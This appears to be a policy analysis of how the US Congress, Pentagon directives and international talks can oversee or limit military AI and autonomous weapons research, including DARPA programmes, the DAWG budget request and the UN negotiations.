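The targeting doctrine approved in April went further. It foresees a move from systems in which a person starts each action to ones in which AI does so while people monitor it, NDTV reports. It also suggests that faster wars and rivals' progress may require fully autonomous systems. The doctrine acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not provide any. The Pentagon responded that a person is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that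 its AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

### How strong are the rules?

The American rules are stricter than most countries'. The United States was among the first to adopt a formal policy on autonomous weapons, and few others have published such a detailed approval process. Britain's standard, "context-appropriate human involvement", is about as vague as the American one, while China and Russia publish much less about how they approve weapons. CSIS called the American review "incredibly rigorous".

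The 2023 revision made the review process easier to use. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who helped draft the 2012 directive, told Breaking Defense that the old version required a review without explaining how to get one. Horowitz said the revision was "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense (2023). The Arms Control Association thought it seemed designed to help the Pentagon bring autonomous weapons into service. Both descriptions are plausible. Clear instructions help developers get a weapon approved, but they also make it harder for developers to skip the review and claim they didn't understand the process.

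The directive's main weakness is that it is only Pentagon policy. Deputy defence secretaries approved both versions, and the deputy secretary can waive the reviews. The June 2026 order also cancelled the previous administration's memorandum on AI and national security in a single sentence. A bill in the Senate would write the approval process into law, but for now the defence secretary can change that process without a vote in Congress.

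The public also knows little about how the process works in practice. Horowitz confirmed that officials were discussing various systems but would not comment on any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The Pentagon publishes no regular count of approvals, refusals or waivers, so outsiders can't tell how often the review has changed or stopped a weapon.

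## Can Congress or international agreements stop a programme?

Congress can stop a DARPA programme by refusing to fund it, as it did in 2003. It rarely does so, and some of the work it defunded that year reportedly continued elsewhere. No international agreement limits research on autonomous weapons. In November 2026 governments agreed to start developing rules for the weapons themselves, but left open whether the rules will be legally binding.

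### The Mansfield Amendment

Mike Mansfield, the Senate majority leader in 1969, thought American science depended too heavily on the Pentagon and wanted civilian agencies to pay for basic research. His amendment to that year's defence act barred the Pentagon from funding any research without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". A year later Congress relaxed the rule to require only a "potential relationship" to a military function, and let the defence secretary decide whether a project had one.

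The strict rule lasted about a year, but it made DARPA's managers more careful to choose work they could defend to Congress. The National Science Foundation took over some of the research that the Pentagon gave up, including a group of materials laboratories that DARPA had started, but it did not have enough money to replace everything. Work on Shakey, the wheeled robot, ended in 1972, and its laboratory moved on to a program that would help a novice repair an air compressor. In 1975 Licklider, who had returned to run his old office, warned AI researchers that DARPA's leaders wanted work that a military customer was ready to take over.

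The amendment was only partly to blame for this. Its strict wording had expired years before Licklider's warning, and Heilmeier had his own reasons for wanting practical results. But the amendment helped end the period when an AI laboratory could get millions of dollars with few questions about what the money was for.

The amendment was counterproductive for anyone who wants less military AI, because it put pressure on the research furthest from weapons and left weapons research alone. A general study of how machines make plans became harder to justify, while a study of how they could plan air raids would have passed easily. When DARPA asked for a large AI budget again in 1983, it promised Congress three military applications.

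### Total Information Awareness

DARPA began the Total Information Awareness programme in 2002, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It wanted software that could search huge collections of records, such as travel bookings and card payments, for signs of a terrorist plot. Someone who rents a lorry and buys a lot of fertiliser is probably a farmer, but the same purchases might deserve attention if the buyer had just travelled with a known suspect. To find such a pattern, the software would have to search the records of millions of people who had done nothing wrong.

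John Poindexter's leadership made the programme easy to attack. Poindexter, a retired admiral, had been President Reagan's national security adviser. A jury convicted him of lying to Congress over the Iran-Contra affair, although an appeals court later overturned the convictions. When newspapers described his plans for the new programme in November 2002, critics of government surveillance on both the left and the right objected.

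In February 2003 Congress gave the Pentagon 90 days to explain the programme or lose the money for it. DARPA sent its report in May and changed the name to Terrorism Information Awareness. The Senate still passed a spending bill in July that would end the funding. Later that month two senators drew attention to another project from Poindexter's office, an online market in which traders could have bet on events in the Middle East, possibly including assassinations. The Pentagon cancelled the market the next day, and Poindexter resigned in August.

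The final law, which took effect that autumn, banned all spending on Terrorism Information Awareness. But it exempted "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools" for foreign intelligence on terrorism. Congress described these tools only in a classified annex. Agencies could use them in military operations abroad, or in foreign intelligence work carried out entirely overseas or entirely against non-US citizens. Congress closed Poindexter's office but let DARPA keep a few of its projects, including translation software and war games.

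In 2006, the journalist Shane Harris reported in *National Journal* that two important parts of the programme had moved to a research group at the National Security Agency's headquarters. The prototype system had been renamed "Basketball", and a project to help analysts and officials anticipate attacks had been renamed "Topsail". The annex is secret, so the public can't tell how much of this Congress had knowingly approved.

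The vote stopped DARPA from building the complete system, but only after considerable public alarm. Voters could easily imagine the government reading their card statements, and the betting market caused a scandal just before the final negotiations. A simulation in which software agents deliver fuel, as in DICE, is unlikely to cause the same alarm.

### What Congress can do short of a ban

Congress normally passes two defence acts a year. The authorisation act sets policy and recommends funding levels, while the appropriations act provides the money. Committees add detailed instructions in the reports that accompany the appropriations bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2026* states that these instructions "should be complied with", although most are not in the text of the law.

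Congress's simplest tool is to cut a programme's budget. The House's authorisation bill for fiscal 2027 would cut nearly $137 million from research on Collaborative Combat Aircraft, the uncrewed jets that fly beside fighters, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. Congress can also restrict a programme until officials meet a condition. An early draft of the bill would have restricted the Navy's use of uncrewed ships until it decided how to operate them, according to Defense Daily's *Appropriators Offer Skepticism On $350B Defense Reconciliation Plan*.

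DARPA is harder to control in this way because its budget lines have such uninformative names. The defence committees get more detail, some of it secret, but other members of Congress who had never heard of DICE would not find it by reading those names.

Congress can also demand reports and enforce those demands in unusual ways. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, notes that the Senate's authorisation bill restricts officials' travel until they meet certain objectives. The House bill would create a programme to track problems with the Pentagon's AI during development and testing as well as use, so the programme could cover a DARPA experiment years before anyone turned the technology into a weapon.

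Lawmakers sometimes put conditions on basic research, but usually to keep it from rivals. One section of the Senate bill would extend a limit on funding for fundamental research with certain academic institutions, according to the contents list published by Bill Sponsor. Another would make it easier for DARPA to hire scientists.

Hearings let members question officials in public, but members can't force them to give useful answers. Defense Daily's *Concerns Raised At SASC Hearing On Unobligated Reconciliation Funds* reported that members at a Senate hearing in July 2026 complained that the Pentagon had not updated them on the cost of the Iran war and had yet to commit most of its 2025 reconciliation money. The Government Accountability Office can investigate in more depth, as it did when it found unfinished work on the Pentagon's ethical principles, but it can only recommend changes.

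Congress may find it harder to get information from outside the Pentagon. President Trump has told federal contractors to notify the White House of congressional requests about their work and to handle those requests jointly with it, according to Defense Daily's *No Path To Defense Reconciliation, Including GOP's $350 Billion, Coons Says*. This matters for DARPA because contractors and universities do nearly all of its research. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, and Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, said before the election that he planned to increase his committee's oversight of contractors if his party won.

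### Duties to report on autonomous weapons

Recent defence acts have given the Pentagon several specific duties on autonomous weapons and advanced AI.

| Duty | Defence act | What the public can see by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the defence committees within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09 | Fiscal 2024 | No published change since the act |
| Report on which lethal autonomous weapons the Pentagon has approved and deployed, until the end of 2029 | Fiscal 2025 | No public count |
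| Tell Congress when the Pentagon waives the directive's reviews | Fiscal 2026 | No public waivers |
| Set up a steering committee on advanced AI by 1 April 2026 and report by 31 January 2027 | Fiscal 2026 | No announcement of members or findings; the report is not yet due |

Despite the lack of public evidence, the Pentagon may have delivered all of the reports, as the law requires. They go to the committees, which can read them in private. Outsiders have no good way to check, so they depend on committee members to complain if a report is late or empty.

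The first duty should soon matter, because the president ordered a revision of the directive in June. But the duty requires notice only after a change, so Congress could learn of looser rules a month after they took effect. It also covers only the directive, not other documents such as the April targeting doctrine.

The act gives the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee a broader job. Its members are to include the deputy defence secretary and other senior officials. It must study where AI is heading, including towards systems that match or exceed people at most tasks, and what rivals are doing. It must also propose how the Pentagon should adopt such systems, limit the risks and keep people able to oversee them. The committee is due to close at the end of 2027.

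This is the only one of the four duties that requires officials to think about a technology before it becomes a weapon. But the committee's members run the department and want it to adopt AI quickly, so they are unlikely to be its harshest critics. The committee can propose policy, but the act gives it no power to stop research.

### A request for $54.6 billion

The fiscal 2027 budget has tested Congress's willingness to support the administration's plans for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon asked for up to $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), a small office created in 2025 to find and test drones and the software that coordinates them. The group had received $225.9 million the year before. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) described the requested increase as apparently the largest in one year for any defence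 programme or office.

Only about $1 billion was in the regular budget. The other $53.6 billion was part of a $350 billion package that Republicans would have to pass through reconciliation. ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production* lists the planned uses of the $53.6 billion, under the heading of a related drone programme:

| Planned use | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Buying uncrewed systems | 16.9 |
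| Counter-drone systems | 14.4 |
| Moving supplies under attack | 13.5 |
| Software and systems that let machines work together | 4.5 |
| Institutional systems and personnel | 4.3 |

The $4.5 billion for machines that work together is the part closest to DARPA's research. It is 8 per cent of the total, but slightly more than DARPA's whole ordinary budget for 2026.

The Pentagon placed the DAWG request in its research budget, although much of the money would buy equipment. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney defended this in DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026), saying that drones change within weeks, so the Pentagon would not be buying one fixed design for years. This fairly describes drone warfare in Ukraine. But it also makes research hard to distinguish from weapons in the Pentagon's largest request for autonomy, and much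 of the Pentagon's oversight relies on that distinction.

Lawmakers objected that policy had not kept up with the weapons. At a hearing in May, Senator Joni Ernst, a Republican, said the Pentagon was combining AI-driven targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace its directive "was not designed to contemplate". Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, agreed that the policy "absolutely needs updating", according to Military Times' *Pentagon policy isn’t keeping pace with autonomous weapons, senators argue* (2026). Senator Slotkin said Congress, rather than private companies, should set the limits.

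Ernst and Michael may want very different updates. The Cipher Brief reported that Michael gave the example of an interceptor in space that might have to hit a Chinese missile within 90 seconds of its launch. A rule that suits such a weapon would leave almost no time for human judgement, as critics of missile defence complained in the 1980s.

The second objection, to how the Pentagon wanted to get the money, has had much more effect. The House Appropriations Committee called the plan "risky and uncoordinated", according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*. The Senate Appropriations Committee complained that one-time money gives companies little reason to invest in new factories. It added that the Pentagon had committed only half of its 2025 reconciliation money almost a year after Congress provided it.

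Neither committee tried to close DAWG. The House version of the spending bill gives it $1 billion, more than four times its 2026 budget. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that the Senate version includes an additional $3 billion for it. Most lawmakers who control the funding therefore seem to want a rapid increase, though a much smaller one than the Pentagon requested.

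The reconciliation package is now very unlikely to pass. House Republicans told Santaliz that it could not pass without spending cuts to pay for it (*Republicans lost hope in Reconciliation 3.0*, 2026). On 5 December the White House budget director, Russell Vought, conceded that it was probably a dead end, according to Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path*, though he still hoped to find the money by other means. Michael had said that if Congress refused, the Pentagon would consider giving up some expensive conventional weapons to keep paying for drones.

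So far Congress has enacted only stopgap funding for DAWG in 2027, at roughly the old level. The package stalled mainly over the national debt and the choice of procedure, and concern about autonomous weapons had little to do with it. A later spending bill without those problems could restore much of the money.

### A command for autonomous warfare

The Pentagon has been reorganising this work while Congress is still debating tens of billions of dollars in funding for DAWG. In June 2026 Hegseth put DAWG's activities under a new manager for uncrewed systems. In October an official announced that a task force within Special Operations Command would absorb the group, according to UA.News' *Pentagon incorporates DAWG into new autonomous warfare group*.

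The task force is meant to prepare for a larger Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on 30 September. A four-star officer would lead the command, which would help spread autonomous and robotic systems across the armed forces. The Pentagon wants the command in place by October 2027.

Congress can't easily stop the president from creating the command. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that the president can do so under an existing law and has 60 days afterwards to notify Congress. But the Senate would have to confirm the commander, and Congress may also have to pass a law before the command could have its own powers to buy equipment, as Hegseth wants.

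The Senate Armed Services Committee's authorisation bill would approve a similar command with its own budget line, career paths and authority to test weapons. The separate budget line would at least show Congress how much the command spends. The House bill has no such section, and Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported in early December that the head of the House Armed Services Committee had signalled difficulties. The Pentagon plans to choose a commander for the president to nominate by early January.

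The House passed its version of the authorisation bill by 216 votes to 212 in July, as Lee (2026) reported in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*. A week earlier, Senate Democrats had blocked debate on the Senate version because of the Iran war. Negotiators were still working on a final text in late November, according to Huber (2026) in *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who’s Checking the Strategy?*. Until they finish, none of the new reporting duties or limits in either version is law.

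### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons considered especially cruel or indiscriminate. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement.

Most countries want a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. On 29 October 2026 a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution calling for negotiations. Fakti's *UN begins debate on “killer robots”* lists the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea as the five against. China, Iran and Saudi Arabia abstained. Several of the countries most likely to build these weapons therefore did not vote for the resolution.

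The vote could not bind the convention's members, who met in Geneva three weeks later. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed starting negotiations. Some delegations rejected the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The final decision, on 21 November, gives a group of government experts two years to work out an agreement. The group will also recommend whether the agreement should be legally binding, Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported.

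Campaigners called this a "watered-down mandate". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a significant achievement, though she admitted that people could view it positively or negatively, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. The decision gives the experts a text to write, which years of discussion had not done. But the United States or Russia can still block a binding result in 2028, as either could in 2026.

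The countries that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the convention. Countries did this for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, after talks under the same convention failed to produce a ban. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might discourage companies and smaller armies from using them, but it would not bind DARPA unless the United States joined.

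The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can predict, and to restrict the development and use of others. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have banned a new weapon before any army routinely used it. In 1995 they agreed to prohibit lasers designed to blind people. That protocol, which the United States joined in 2009, bans using and transferring such lasers but not researching them.

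### What Trump and Xi agreed

The United States and China have also discussed AI directly. After a summit in September 2026, the US government announced regular talks and a channel for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other. Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November and said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary, but he did not describe any. China said that AI should remain "always under human control".

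Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, went further and said the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this. In 2024 Xi and President Biden had agreed more narrowly, and in writing, that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

Either side could easily claim to comply with Bessent's version, because an officer is involved in the decision whether they launch a swarm and then leave it unsupervised or study each target for ten minutes. Neither government has proposed a way to check what the other does, and DARPA could run all its current programmes without going against anything the two leaders said in public.

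The incident channel may be more useful. If an American drone strayed across a boundary because of a software fault, a quick explanation could stop China from treating it as an attack. Someone would first have to notice the fault, and officials would have to admit it quickly.

### Why research is harder to limit

A rule on the use of weapons applies to specific events. When a weapon hits a building, for example, investigators can ask who launched it and what it could recognise. Fielding a weapon also leaves evidence, such as contracts, training manuals and machines in depots, whereas research may leave only code and a few graphs.

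America's own policy makes the same distinction. In War on the Rocks' *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), a former Pentagon official whose office rewrote Directive 3000.09 called it a myth that the directive regulates research, experiments or prototypes. Only its general design standards can apply at those stages.

A treaty on research would also have to separate work on weapons from other work. The RACER software that drove explosives to a minefield could also drive medicine to a cut-off village. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 handles a similar difficulty with a ban based on purpose, which forbids countries to develop or keep germs and toxins in types and amounts that have no peaceful justification. The Soviet Union signed it but ran an enormous secret weapons programme for years, because the treaty provided no inspectors to check the purpose of the work.

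Inspectors of AI research would need a list of the laboratories and companies involved. They would have to read code, training data and test results, and repeat the review whenever engineers changed the software. Governments would resist this because the same files could reveal how their weapons choose a manoeuvre or recognise a decoy.

Counting computer chips would help inspectors monitor some research, because training the largest AI models takes huge data centres that use a lot of electricity and are hard to hide. But a program that flies a dogfight is far smaller than a leading language model. DICE's agents could run on existing models, so inspectors looking for a large new training run might not find one.

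Inspectors would also flag legal projects by mistake. Suppose a country has 1,000 research projects on autonomy and ten of them secretly break a treaty. Inspectors have a test that flags 90 per cent of the forbidden projects and only 5 per cent of the legal ones. They would flag nine violations and about 50 legal projects, so roughly five out of every six flagged projects would be legal. They could investigate each one more closely, but that would take time and expose more secrets.

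Another approach is to ban a visible step that research needs. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, which other countries had ways to detect, but it still allowed research on nuclear weapons. Governments could similarly ban live tests of weapons that choose human targets. This would catch some tests on open ranges but miss simulations, where DARPA's dogfighting agents learned to fight and where all of DICE's tests will take place.

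A government can limit its own research without solving most of these problems. The European Defence Fund refuses to pay for certain autonomous weapons, and it can ask applicants about their plans before funding them. Congress can likewise question DARPA before funding its work. For example, it could make funding for DICE's second phase depend on a test of how quickly a person can stop 500 agents, without having to find out what China is doing or wait for the talks in Geneva to finish.
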